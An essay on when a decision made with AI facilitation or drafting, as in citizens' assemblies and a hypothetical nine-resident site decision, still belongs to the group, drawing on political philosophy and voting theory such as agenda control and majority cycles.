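# When an AI-assisted group decision remains the group's own

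## How groups deliberate and where AI enters

Deliberative democracy is the theory that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the reasoning that leads to it. Votes still count, but on this view a majority has a weaker claim to speak for the public if its members have never heard one another's reasons. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) names Jürgen Habermas, James Fishkin and John Dryzek among the thinkers behind the theory and sets out its requirements. Participants should know the relevant facts, have roughly equal chances to speak and be heard, argue about the common good, and stay open to changing their minds. People should also be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion.

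That is a lot to ask of a whole electorate, so practitioners have mostly tried it with small groups. A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who study a public question and give a judgement on it. A citizens' assembly is one kind, and organisers also use the names jury, panel and council. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual from a research institute that promotes these bodies, lists 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, based on a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), by Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, reports that the total has since passed 1,000.

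### How a citizens' assembly works

Organisers recruit members through two lotteries. They write to a random sample of between 2,000 and 30,000 people, then draw members at random from those who say yes, balancing the group so that it roughly matches the community in gender, age, location and a marker of social class, such as education. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* puts the usual size of a local assembly at 25 to 40 people, while national ones in Ireland and France have had between 100 and 185. Fort Collins, Colorado, ran a smaller one in 2025 to settle the future of the Hughes site, about 165 acres of public land where a stadium once stood. According to the City of Fort Collins' *Engaging the Community on the Future of Hughes*, 15,000 households received invitations for twenty seats.

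The members then learn about the subject. They read an information kit of 50 to 200 pages, prepared by a panel of experts and stakeholders with differing views, then question speakers and can request others. Next they discuss the subject, much of the time in small groups, each run by a non-voting facilitator, who is a person or, more recently, an AI. The small groups draft recommendations, and the full assembly reviews them, usually through several revisions. In the last session the members vote on each recommendation. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold at 75 to 80 per cent support and advises that members should always have the final say over the wording. The whole process takes at least four full days, and many national assemblies sit for 15 to 25.

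The Fort Collins delegates met for 30 hours over two weekends. Their report, the City of Fort Collins' *Hughes Civic Assembly* (2025), contains only their own words, apart from headings and explanatory notes by staff and four spelling corrections. On the last day, 14 of the 19 delegates who voted (74 per cent) supported a "conservation/cultural/educational center", just short of the 75 per cent needed to pass. Fifteen supported a "multi-use center" for public gatherings, a wildlife hospital, education and Indigenous culture, which passed. The two proposals overlap a great deal, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference in support came from their content and how much from their presentation. The city council adopted a modified version of the assembly's plan in September 2025. In November, the city's voters upheld it over a rival proposal to make the whole site a protected natural area,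 as New America's *The People's Plan for Hughes* (2025) recounts.

### Six stages, and what AI does at each

Decisions in committees and assemblies pass through the same six stages, though in a committee one person may handle several of them in an afternoon. Someone sets the question, someone supplies information, the members discuss, someone summarises the discussion, someone drafts a text, and the members ratify or reject it. People other than the members have always taken part in most of these stages: officials choose the question, experts brief the group, a chair decides who speaks next, and a secretary writes the minutes.

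AI can now do part of each job. Sammy McKinney of Cambridge, who studies AI in citizens' assemblies, has listed eleven uses for it, nine of which fit into the six stages.

| Stage | What happens there | Uses of AI on McKinney's list |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | Organisers fix what the group will decide and among which options | Clustering public input |
| Supplying information | Members read, listen and question experts | Simplifying and summarising materials; suggesting questions for speakers; answering members' questions |
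| Discussion | Members exchange views and reasons | Facilitating; measuring the quality of the talk; playing devil's advocate |
| Summarising | Someone reports back what the members said | Combining the results of many small groups |
| Drafting | Someone turns the discussion into a text | Proposing consensus statements |
| Ratifying | Members accept or reject the text | None |

The remaining two are translation, which can help at any stage, and explaining the results to the wider public afterwards.

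A group's agenda is made up of the question, the options and the order in which the group takes them, and it can settle a good deal before anyone speaks. In Fort Collins, voters had limited the Hughes site in 2021 to parks, recreation, natural areas, wildlife rescue and education, and the city asked the delegates for a use within those limits, so they could not choose housing. Organisers who bring AI in this early mostly want it to sort public comments. StateScoop reported that officials in Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it this way in 2025 for a 25-year plan, and Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* put the turnout at nearly 8,000 residents in a month. Few officials have time to read comments from that many people, but whoever groups the comments into themes, or builds the software that does, has some influence over which themes people discuss later.

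At the information stage, AI mostly repackages existing material. Chwalisz and colleagues describe tools that turn a long, text-heavy pack into podcasts, videos or pictures, and a proposal to use AI to cut a long list of members' questions down to a number that an expert can answer. A chatbot that answers the questions itself goes further and is riskier, because an error or slant in its answers can reach every table with nobody there to contradict it. Experts have slants too, but organisers can invite two who disagree. Weinberg adds that software that adjusts the briefing to each person's background may leave people in the same discussion working from different facts.

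AI tools used during discussion vary widely in how much they leave to people. Stanford University's online platform gives everyone in a small group the same speaking time and prompts those who have been silent for a while. In Japan, members of some assemblies first answer questions alone in Cartographer, an app from the group Plural Reality, about what they think and what they do not yet understand. Their answers appear on a screen at the table before the discussion begins. Other tools only send a human facilitator private hints about who has not spoken or which theme the group has missed.

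Many facilitators would say that summarising is more than clerical work. One told Chwalisz and colleagues that clustering ideas into themes "is the heart of the process". At a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, software transcribed, summarised and translated the table discussions, and the members and facilitators corrected the result (DemocracyNext, *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly*, 2026).

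Drafting goes a step beyond summary because the drafter has to choose which position to state. An AI mediator is a system that takes in members' views and drafts a group statement, a text meant to express their common position. The members can then accept or reject it. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Human drafters do the same job, and anyone who has sat on a committee knows that writing the first version gives the drafter an advantage.

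Ratification stayed with the members in all the assemblies above. Some researchers would go further and build AI delegates, which argue, rank or vote on behalf of one member after training on that member's stated preferences. Chwalisz and colleagues object that members then never have to work out their own views. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue strongly for AI in deliberation but would keep language models, the systems behind chatbots, at a distance from formal decisions.

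### Why people want AI there

Money is the plainest reason. DemocracyNext reports costs from 47,500 US dollars for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a large national one in France, with a significant part going to paying members and hiring skilled facilitators. The City of Fort Collins appropriated $150,000 for its assembly, or $7,500 per delegate for two weekends. Skilled facilitators are also scarce. With software, the cost of adding a participant is mostly computing time, and Enríquez and colleagues note that the price of running a model at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

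Scale is a harder problem because money is only part of it. Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, describes a trilemma among political equality, deliberation and mass participation. He argues that societies using their familiar institutions to secure any two of these will usually lose the third. If a random sample deliberates, everyone has had an equal chance of a seat, but nearly everyone is left out. If the deliberation is open to everyone, the people who turn up will not be representative of the public. A referendum lets everyone take part on equal terms, but having one vote among millions gives a person little reason to study the question.

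Fishkin's own solution, developed with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, is Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to deliberate in small groups. It would take hundreds of thousands of groups, so he and his Stanford collaborators have worked on an automated moderator. One process on their platform involved 2,069 small groups, which would have required more than 500 human moderators working in 19 languages.

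AI eases only part of the trilemma. It can do the work of missing moderators and process more comments than any staff could read, but participants still have to find the hours, and voters have no more reason than before to spend a weekend on pension law. Deliberation Day addresses this by paying participants. In practice, involving more people still tends to mean less depth. When California consulted people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires through its Engaged California platform, more than 900 took part and left more than 1,300 comments, according to an opinion piece in the Miami Herald. That is about forty-five times as many participants as in the Fort Collins assembly, but they left about one and a half comments each, while the assembly's members spent thirty hours in a room.

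Advocates also hope AI will give people a more equal voice. Town halls favour people with free time, confidence and skill with words, and Enríquez and colleagues list working parents, shift workers and people speaking a second language as those who lose out. AI can translate for them, simplify technical documents, or help them express views they struggle to put into words. A good facilitator does much of this too, if the group has one. But equal treatment by software may not give people an equal voice. Chwalisz and colleagues point out that some people can do more with less speaking time than others, so giving everyone the same number of minutes may not reduce practised speakers' advantage. Help with wording can also easily become writing the whole contribution, and then the other participants are responding partly to the software.

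Chwalisz and colleagues worry mostly about how AI assistance affects the participants, who may leave an assembly less practised at deliberating than they could have been. But even if members' skills don't suffer, they could still have reason to question whether the decision was their own.

### Nine residents and a vacant site

Suppose a town owns a vacant site and asks nine people who live nearby to decide whether it should become a park, housing or a car park. The council has promised to do what they decide. Each option has supporters among the nine, but none has a majority. The council can't afford a facilitator, so it gives them an AI. The AI briefs them on the site, asks each person for their views, asks follow-up questions, periodically sums up the discussion, and at the end drafts a group statement for them to vote on.

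The evening goes well. A woman who rarely speaks at public meetings talks for ten minutes about her daughter's rent. A man who works nights explains why he needs somewhere to park at four in the afternoon. The next summary lists his point under "convenience", which is not quite what he meant, but he lets it go. After two hours the AI produces a statement favouring a park with a few parking spaces along one edge. All nine vote for it, some gladly and some because they can live with it. Nobody has lied to them or pressured them.

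Suppose the same nine people would also have approved a statement in favour of housing if the AI had drafted one. It could have done so from the same opinions, by opening with the rent instead of the lack of green space. The residents do not know that they would have approved either statement. A human chair who liked parks might have swayed them just as easily, and people do not usually conclude that a committee with a strong chair has decided nothing. Still, the nine could reasonably ask whether they chose the park or only agreed to the AI's choice, and how they could find out.

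## What it means for a decision to belong to a group

A group is the author of a decision when its members' own views and reasons settle what it decides. Who writes the text matters little. A secretary can write every word of a resolution that belongs entirely to the committee. If someone else had settled what the nine residents' statement would say, typing it themselves would not have made them its authors.

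### A good plan from outside and a bad one from within

The vacant site could have been dealt with in two other ways, neither involving AI. In the first, the council ignores the residents and brings in a planner who has studied hundreds of such sites. She picks a park, which is the best use of the land, and all nine residents are delighted. In the second, the nine meet on their own, argue for an evening, misread the traffic figures and vote for a car park, which stands half empty for a decade. The car park is a mistake, but the decision was the residents' own. They can explain why they chose it, and the neighbours are right to complain to them about it. It would make no sense to thank them for the park, because the planner chose it.

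So a correct decision may have no author in the group, even though a group can author a bad one. Lovett and Zuehl argue for the first point in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* by imagining a reliable deity who creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They admit that a society as unjust as ours would have weighty reasons to replace its legislature with the algorithm, but they think people would still lose something. The loss can't be that some people gain power over others, because everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm. Some philosophers find the case too fantastic to judge. Lovett and Zuehl answer that it is a high-tech version of an old complaint that constitutions can leave the living under the rule of the dead.

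Legitimacy is also different from whether a decision belongs to the group. A decision is legitimate if its makers had the right to make it. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) examines one answer a democrat can give to why anyone ought to obey a law, which is that all of us had "an equal say" in making it. But a council may have the right to appoint the planner, and then her park is legitimate without being the residents' decision. Conversely, if the nine voted, after careful thought, to extend their car park over a neighbour's garden, the decision would be entirely theirs even though they had no right to make it.

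People who call a decision "ours" often mean that it is popular or that it matches what they wanted. The planner's park meets both conditions. *Democracy without Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) cites the philosopher Niko Kolodny's distinction between an outcome's "correspondence" with people's preferences and their "contributory influence" on it. Correspondence can result from luck or an outsider's good guess. Lovett and Zuehl note that even a popular dictator's power does not come from the people's support if they could not easily remove him, and that they have then authored very little.

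Collective self-determination is a wider notion: a group's standing power to settle its own affairs, which it exercises by authoring particular decisions. The nine residents hardly have this power, since the council asked them one question about one site. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) tests three theories of why it matters against the end of colonial rule. If colonialism was wrong only because the colonisers governed unjustly, the colonised would have had no grounds to object to a fair and competent colonial governor. Stilz prefers an "associative" view, on which people have "maker" interests in taking part in shared political projects that they value, and receiving a good result from someone else does not satisfy those interests.

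Anyone who holds such a view has to explain who "the people" are. David Miller, criticising Stilz and Jeremy Waldron, argues that the view risks becoming nationalism if culture defines the people, and voluntarism if a people exists only where its members affirm the regime. The council has answered that question for the nine, which makes them an easier case than a nation.

### Who may draft and who must enact

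Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), argues that the people subject to laws ought to be their author. The general will should govern them. It aims at the common interest, whereas the "will of all" is only the sum of what each person wants privately. Because he thinks the people always wants its own good but does not always see it, Rousseau brings in a lawgiver, an outsider of extraordinary ability who drafts the laws. Ideally, the lawgiver would be an intelligence that understood every human passion without feeling any, and whose happiness did not depend on ours. He notes that most Greek cities gave the job to foreigners.

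The lawgiver may draft laws but not enact them. Only a free vote of the people can show that a draft agrees with the general will. The people cannot give away their right to vote on the laws, even if they want to, because they can transfer their power to someone else but not their will.

An AI mediator fits Rousseau's description of the lawgiver uncomfortably well, because it has no stake in the site and no vote. Rousseau's rule would require the nine to vote freely on its draft, which they did, and each to ask what was best for all nine, not only for their own parking. But the rule has a weakness, because Rousseau thinks ordinary people cannot follow the lawgiver's reasoning, so the lawgiver must lead them by "persuading without convincing", usually by crediting the laws to the gods. A people could then vote freely for laws without ever having understood the reasons for them, and it is hard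 to see how that would make the people the author of those laws in more than name.

Rousseau also wanted citizens to form their opinions separately, each thinking "only his own thoughts", because a faction reduces the number of independent opinions that go into the result. Few supporters of deliberation would agree with him, but if nine residents take most of their arguments from the same AI, their votes may reflect fewer than nine independent opinions.

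Unlike Rousseau, Habermas gives conviction a role. In *Between Facts and Norms*, Habermas (1999) writes that citizens are autonomous only if they can see themselves as authors of the norms they have to obey. A norm is valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse, by which he means a public and inclusive exchange whose participants have equal rights to speak, are sincere, and are swayed only by the better argument. He also accepts fair bargaining, and a majority vote normally links the discussion to a decision. It does not matter who first proposes a norm. Habermas (1998) describes people who "convince one another" that a norm put to them as a hypothesis deserves recognition. The AI may therefore suggest the park, as long as the residents then convince one another that it is right, or at least a fair compromise.

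Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, applies this theory to language models and concludes that they can originate contributions to public debate but are not full participants, because they share no form of life with the people they address and cannot take responsibility for their claims. The people who develop, use and spread the models must therefore disclose that an AI wrote the text and check its claims. Someone at the residents' meeting would have had to check the briefing and notice that "convenience" was the wrong word for a night worker's parking problem.

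Even if the discussion were run perfectly, Habermas's principle would not explain why the nine ended up with the park. It requires only that they could have agreed to the decision, and they could also have agreed to housing.

### What makes a choice joint

Rousseau and Habermas had whole peoples in mind. Philosophers of action start with smaller groups, such as two people going for a walk, and ask what must be true for "we intend to walk" to mean more than "I intend to walk, and so do you".

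Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, argues that two people who share an intention are jointly committed to intend "as a body", which roughly means acting, as far as they can, like a single body with that intention. The commitment arises when each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know it. After that, neither can change the plan or drop out without the other's agreement, and each owes it to the other to play their part. In one example, Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops when Queenie says she is going no further. Rom is entitled to object that she can't just decide that. Gilbert also argues that neither person need personally intend what they jointly intend. Two hikers who set out for the top of a hill may each have privately decided to stop halfway, but their shared plan is still to reach the top. Gilbert (2022),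 in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, adds that the parties may even have personal goals contrary to the collective one.

The nine meet this standard. They voted openly in front of one another, and those who would have preferred a car park are now as committed to the park as the rest. But a joint commitment can begin in almost any way. Gilbert imagines Isobel telling Jake and Kirsten to go to London together. They exchange pleased glances and start planning, and from then on the intention is theirs. Gilbert also accepts that an agreement made under threat can create a shared intention. Her account explains well why the residents are answerable to one another for the park, but it is much less useful for judging whether they chose it.

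Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, requires more. He builds shared intention out of individuals' intentions. Each person intends that they act together, partly by way of the others' intentions and through detailed plans that fit together. Each is also willing to help the others if needed and adjusts to them along the way, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Two people who each intend to force the other to come on a walk do not share an intention to walk together. Two people travelling to New York do not share an intention to go there together if one wants to drive and the other intends to trick him onto the train.

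The residents might fall short here. Suppose one voted for the park expecting a playground and another expecting quiet. Bratman allows for such conflicts if both want to resolve them, but a smoothly worded statement could hide the conflict from them. They also have to respond to each other. If the others hear from the man who works nights mainly through the AI's summaries, they are responding to the AI's version of his views. Bratman limits his account to small groups without unequal authority, which excludes orchestras with a conductor and school trips led by a teacher. The AI has no formal authority over the nine residents, but its role is close to a conductor's because it decides what to ask next and what goes in the draft.

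In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can itself be an agent, with judgements and goals that it forms through its procedures and acts on. The group's judgements depend on what its members think, but a majority vote on each question can't always determine them, because majorities on connected questions can contradict each other. To be this kind of agent, the nine would need a way to keep their judgements consistent from one decision to the next, and after a single evening they have made almost no judgements as a group. A city council or standing committee is a better candidate.

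This idea doesn't require people to do the reconciling, so a committee could leave most of it to an AI and still count as an agent with a coherent set of judgements. Lovett and Zuehl object to a related family of views, in which "The People" is a group agent with a will distinct from that of any citizen. They say it is mysterious how this agent's autonomy would add to the citizens' own. The same worry applies here, because the group might have decided without any of its members having done much deciding.

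### How the outcome has to come from the members

Lovett and Zuehl take Bratman's idea of shared intention and add an account of how the intention must be connected to the result. People are joint authors of something when it expresses their authentic joint intentions. An outcome expresses an intention only if it comes from that intention in the normal way. Approving of the outcome is not enough, and some causal routes don't count. For example, if a third party constantly arranges the world so that people's joint intentions come true, those people may not be authors of what happens. Authentic intentions must not result from manipulation, and people must also have options that they see as acceptable and importantly different from each other.

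Sharing a goal is not enough, because the group must also have other options. The American privates who helped to liberate France presumably wanted France liberated as much as their generals did. But they were not ruling themselves, because officers would have punished anyone who tried to organise an invasion of some other country instead. Lovett and Zuehl also consider a country that elects a right-wing party. Had the Communists won, a foreign power would have installed the same right-wing party by a coup. They think this impairs the voters' authorship, even though the voters got the government they chose. The nine residents would be in a similar position if the AI would have steered any discussion to a park.

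Another of their cases resembles a group that trusts its AI. In some small societies, elders may make the important decisions but have no power to enforce them beyond the community's acceptance. The people there have authored their rule by elders, but they have not authored the elders' policies unless they also determine what the elders do. Similarly, nine residents who could switch the AI off at any time, and who keep it on because it seems sensible, have authored their reliance on it, but that does not mean they have authored the decision about the park.

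This account raises a difficulty for mini-publics, with or without AI. Lovett and Zuehl doubt that a legislature chosen by lot could make the public the author of its laws, because what most people want would no longer influence policy. In their view, it isn't enough that the others would have agreed if they had been in the room, because authorship requires an actual causal connection. An assembly can still author its own recommendations, but for the town to author the result, the townspeople have to play some part in producing it, as voters in Fort Collins did when they upheld a plan based on their assembly's work.

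### Can a large group author anything?

Sceptics think "author" is too strong a word for a citizen's part in a collective decision. They argue that I can choose my own career but have only one say among millions in what my country decides, so the value of running my own life cannot carry over to politics. Kolodny reasons this way and concludes that democracy matters because it keeps some people from standing above others. Benjamin Constant had already complained that in a large modern state the individual's influence is "lost in the multitude". If the sceptics are right, AI cannot take authorship away from a public that never had it, and the only remaining question is whether AI gives some people more power than others.

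Lovett and Zuehl reply that a vote can contribute to a result without tipping it, and that joint authorship does not require individual control. The clarinettist in a jazz quartet is an author of the song, though the drummer can change its tempo. Authorship also does not shrink with each person's share of influence. It depends on how far the joint intention shaped the outcome, and an intention can have great influence precisely because millions of people share it. In *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*, Neufeld (2019) also extends an amended version of Bratman's theory to a whole citizenry.

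Critics can object that if individual shares do not matter, people should not mind if the whole country votes on whom they marry. Lovett and Zuehl point out that people would often lose such votes, and that even when they won, their authorship would be fragile because it depended on how others voted. They concede that the losing side in politics has less authorship than the winners. But losers can still author a policy's general character. For example, Britons who disagree over whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can jointly author its existence.

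The reply about scale depends on the claim that millions of voters share an intention, and that claim is shaky. Lovett and Zuehl have to weaken the requirement that everyone knows about everyone else's intentions, and they leave open how. Lovett (2020) also argues that if citizens are as ignorant, irrational and malleable as many political scientists believe, they cannot enjoy this kind of autonomy, because they do not know what their choices will lead to and other people have too much influence over them.

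Scepticism about nations is therefore a serious position, but it has much less force against nine people in a room, where everyone can hear everyone else and one person's change of mind can change the result. Equality can't be all that matters either, because nine residents who were all equally subject to the AI's preference for parks would surely still have something to complain about.

### How AI assistance could end authorship

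The case against the residents' authorship runs as follows.

1. A group authors a decision only as far as its members' own views and reasons settle what it decides.
2. On some questions those views and reasons leave two or more outcomes that the members would accept.
3. Unless the members notice this and choose between those outcomes themselves, something else will settle which one they reach.
4. When an AI orders the topics, sums up and drafts, its own tendencies can be what settles it.
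5. The members will approve the result anyway, because it is one of the outcomes they find acceptable.

It follows that AI assistance can end a group's authorship of the choice between acceptable outcomes, even when the vote is unanimous.

Anyone who thinks that approval makes a decision the group's own will reject the first premise, but they then have to explain why the planner's park would not have become the residents' decision if she had shown them the drawings and they had clapped. The second premise is a factual claim about particular groups, and it is true of the nine because it is part of the story. The third lets the members avoid the conclusion if they put the park and housing side by side and vote between them. James Wilson argues in *An Autonomy-Based Argument for Democracy* (2021) that one person can direct another's will by shaping the context in which the other chooses, and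 that the person directed then has a claim to a share of authority over the arrangement. This gives the fourth premise some support, because an order of topics and a first draft are part of the context of a vote.

The argument applies to human chairs as well as to AI. One might object that it therefore proves too much, but chairs do sometimes make decisions that their committees believe they made themselves, as many people who have served under a skilful chair know. By the same argument, AI can do this too. We would need experiments to find out whether it does so more than human chairs do.

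The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. If the nine would have voted down a car park however the AI had drafted it, the decision not to have one is their own, much as people who disagree about health spending can share the decision to have a health service.

### Substitution

The choice between the park and housing is an example of substitution, which occurs when the AI's dispositions, rather than the members' views and reasons, settle which of several acceptable outcomes a group reaches. A disposition here is a stable tendency that comes from the AI's training, instructions or settings, such as a habit of opening drafts with the concern that most people mentioned. An AI can have such a tendency without wanting anything.

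To make this exact, let V be the members' views and reasons, D the AI's dispositions, and O(V, D) the outcome that the two produce together. Substitution has taken place between outcomes *a* and *b* when all of the following hold:

- Given V, the members would approve either *a* or *b* if someone put it to them.
- O(V, D) = *a*, but O(V, D′) = *b* for some other dispositions D′ that an equally competent and honest AI might have had.
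- The members did not themselves choose *a* over *b*.

Under the last condition, a decision still belongs to a group that does its own choosing. If the residents had compared the park with housing and preferred the park for reasons of their own, the choice would be theirs, even if a different AI would never have prompted them to compare the two.

V stands for the views that members hold when the AI starts a given task, and these can change over an evening. If the residents turn against housing because the AI tells them that the site floods, the new view is theirs and belongs in V from then on. If they turn against housing only because the AI kept returning to the park, the change belongs with D. Real cases will often be hard to sort, since a fact can be true and relevant and also chosen for its effect.

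Substitution differs from steering, which is any shift in what groups decide that the facilitator or mediator causes. An AI that gets a quiet woman to talk about her daughter's rent may shift the group towards housing. That is steering, but it is not substitution if her reasons moved the others. Substitution can also occur without any shift from what the group would decide under the usual arrangement, for instance if an AI that favours parks replaces a human chair who favoured them just as much.

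A group can also knowingly accept substitution. If the nine agree that either use would be fine and tell the AI to pick one, the shortlist and the decision to delegate the final choice are their own, though the AI's dispositions still determine which use they get. This is often harmless, as when the AI chooses whether to put parking spaces on the east or west edge of a park.

### Six candidate conditions

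The accounts above suggest six things that one might require before calling a decision the group's own.

| Condition | What it requires | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The members freely accept the outcome put to them | Rousseau's rule that the lawgiver may draft but only the people may enact |
| Responsiveness | The outcome would have been different if the members' views had been different | Kolodny's contributory influence; Lovett and Zuehl's demand that the members' intentions cause the outcome |
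| Faithful representation | What members hear about one another, and what the statement says of them, is accurate | Bratman's mutual adjustment, which fails if people adjust to a distorted version of each other |
| Adoption of outside ideas | Members take up a proposal from elsewhere for reasons of their own | Habermas's hypothetical norms; Gilbert's travellers to London |
| Understanding | Members know what they are deciding and why | Lovett on ignorance; the trouble with "persuading without convincing" |
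| Control over what is handed over | Members decide which tasks go to the AI and can take them back | Rousseau on power and will; the society ruled by elders |

The table is not a checklist, because some conditions may turn out to be unnecessary, and a group can meet one while badly failing another. For example, the nine plainly approved the park. The process may also have been quite responsive, since the AI would presumably have drafted something else if they had all hated parks. But the AI still made the choice between the park and housing.

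## Why members' views alone do not fix the outcome

The story assumes that the nine residents would have approved either a park or housing. Voting theory gives some reason to think that decisions this open are not rare in real groups. Long before AI, the same opinions in a committee could produce several decisions, depending on how someone collected, ordered and combined them.

### Three rankings and no winner

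Suppose the residents rank the three uses of the site and split evenly:

- Three park supporters put the park first, housing second and the car park last.
- Three housing supporters put housing first, the car park second and the park last.
- Three car-park supporters put the car park first, the park second and housing last.

In a vote between the park and housing, the park wins 6 to 3 because the car-park supporters prefer it. Housing beats the car park by the same margin, and so does the car park against the park. Each option loses to one of the others, which voting theorists call a majority cycle.

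A committee would normally vote on two options and then put the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park or housing | Park | Park or car park | Car park |
| Housing or car park | Housing | Housing or park | Park |
| Car park or park | Car park | Car park or housing | Housing |

The option introduced last wins. A chair who wants a park can get it by suggesting that the group vote between housing and the car park first, which sounds reasonable.

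Residents who know the order in advance can vote tactically. If the car park comes last, the park supporters can see that the park would lose to it, so they do better to back housing in the first round, and housing wins. But the result still depends on the order, because the three orders produce three different winners even if everyone votes tactically.

An AI facilitator would probably narrow the discussion with a broad question instead of holding formal votes. Three such questions, none of them loaded, would each produce a different winner if every resident backs the side that includes their favourite. If the facilitator asks whether to develop the site or keep it green, six choose to develop, and housing then beats the car park. If it asks whether the site should be for people or for cars, six say people, and the park then beats housing. If it asks whether to put up buildings or leave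 the site open, six want it open, and the car park then beats the park.

The cycle depends on how people rank the options they like less. If the car-park supporters came to rank housing second, housing would beat both rivals by 6 to 3, whatever the order of the votes. Even without a cycle, the method of counting can matter. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters. Four rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* last, two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and one ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. If only first choices count, *a* wins with four. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, *b* beats *a* by 9 points to 8.

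### The flying club

Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, argue that the way an agenda groups the options has a large effect on what a group chooses, and that the effect is regular enough to model. They tried this in a large flying club to which they both belonged. The members were to decide by majority vote, at a single meeting, which aircraft the club would own. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about the rest. Levine and Plott, who had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda, wrote one that should lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet.

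One meeting is weak evidence because nobody can rerun it with a different agenda. The follow-up paper, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), concludes that it appears possible "within a range of circumstances" to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but adds that the limits of that range were not yet known.

In theory, the range of possible outcomes is enormous. Suppose a plan for the site consists of two numbers, the area for housing and the area for parking, and each resident has a favourite combination and prefers plans closer to it. If only one number could vary, the middle resident's favourite would beat every other plan. When two or more can vary, there is almost never an unbeatable plan. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that,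 when no plan is unbeatable, a chain of majority votes connects any plan to any other. Someone who controls the agenda can therefore start with any plan and reach almost any other by proposing the right series of alternatives, with a majority approving every step.

McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to much weaker assumptions about what people want. The chain of votes can end at an outcome that McKelvey calls Pareto dominated, which means that some other option is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. If the nine residents can also vote for a smaller, shabbier park, which all of them rank just below the original one, the car park beats the original park, housing beats the car park, and the shabby park beats housing. Each vote is 6 to 3, and the residents end up with a park that all nine like less than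 the one they started with.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain why committees do not wander about like this all the time. To lead a committee away from the centre of opinion, the person setting the agenda has to know everyone's preferences, and the members have to vote sincerely and act on tiny differences. The number of steps can also be impractically large. The researchers use a circle called the yolk to measure this. If the residents' favourite plans are points on a sheet of paper, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the points on either side. The smaller the yolk, the longer and more erratic a series of proposals must be to lead away from the centre. The researchers argue that outcomes in practice will probably be fairly central.

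Most AI mediators don't need a long series of votes, because members choose between the mediator's draft and no statement. Feld and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the last vote is always between a proposal and the status quo. The agenda setter's best option is then to pick their favourite among the plans that a majority prefers to the status quo. This limits the agenda setter, but it may rule out very few plans if the status quo is a vacant site that everyone is tired of.

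### Counting reasons or counting verdicts

A group can face a similar problem with a single proposal. Suppose the residents agree that a housing plan should go ahead only if it is both needed and affordable.

| Residents | Is it needed? | Is it affordable? | Should it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Three | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of the nine | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

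Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it is why List and Pettit doubt that majority votes can give a group consistent judgements. An AI summarising the residents' reasons would correctly report that most think the plan is needed and most think it is affordable, and would naturally draft a statement in favour. If it summarised their verdicts instead, it would report, also correctly, that six of the nine oppose the plan.

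If the residents go by their verdicts and reject the plan, the council will ask why, and they cannot give a reason that most of them accept. If they go by their reasons and approve it, they override the considered view of six people, each of whom has a consistent reason for saying no. For nine people making one decision, the verdicts probably matter more. A standing committee that has to defend a series of related decisions has a better case for going by the reasons.

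The residents could settle this themselves if someone showed them both counts. But an AI may well not detect that the counts conflict. If it is instructed to organise every summary by theme, it will rely on the reasons in every group it serves. That habit is a disposition in the sense used earlier, even though it has nothing to do with housing.

### When AI writes the options

In the examples so far, the members could notice that an option was missing from the list and ask for it. But an AI mediator chooses from an unlimited set of possible texts, and the members compare only the few they see. The Habermas Machine, for instance, discards most of its drafts in a simulated election before any member reads them.

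A system that can write new options can be a great help, because it can look for an arrangement that has more support than any option on the list. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which British voters could only choose to leave the European Union or stay as they were, although some intermediate arrangement might have had much more support. The park with a few parking spaces was not on the residents' original list either, and all nine voted for it.

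But an AI that has interviewed everyone also has some of the knowledge that McKelvey's agenda setter needs and human chairs usually lack. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict how people would rate statements about abortion, based on their written answers and their ratings of other statements. When two actual ratings differed, GPT-4o predicted their order correctly 86.7 per cent of the time. Few chairs could do as well with a hundred people they had never met, though this is still far short of the perfect knowledge the theorem assumes.

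Since nobody can read every possible text, some researchers try to prove in advance that the chosen text will treat the members fairly. Two such guarantees are now reasonably well developed.

### Generative social choice

Fish and colleagues introduced generative social choice, which applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to options written by a language model. The model also predicts how people would rate the options, and a voting procedure with proven properties chooses among them. The result is a slate, a short list of statements that together represent a population's views.

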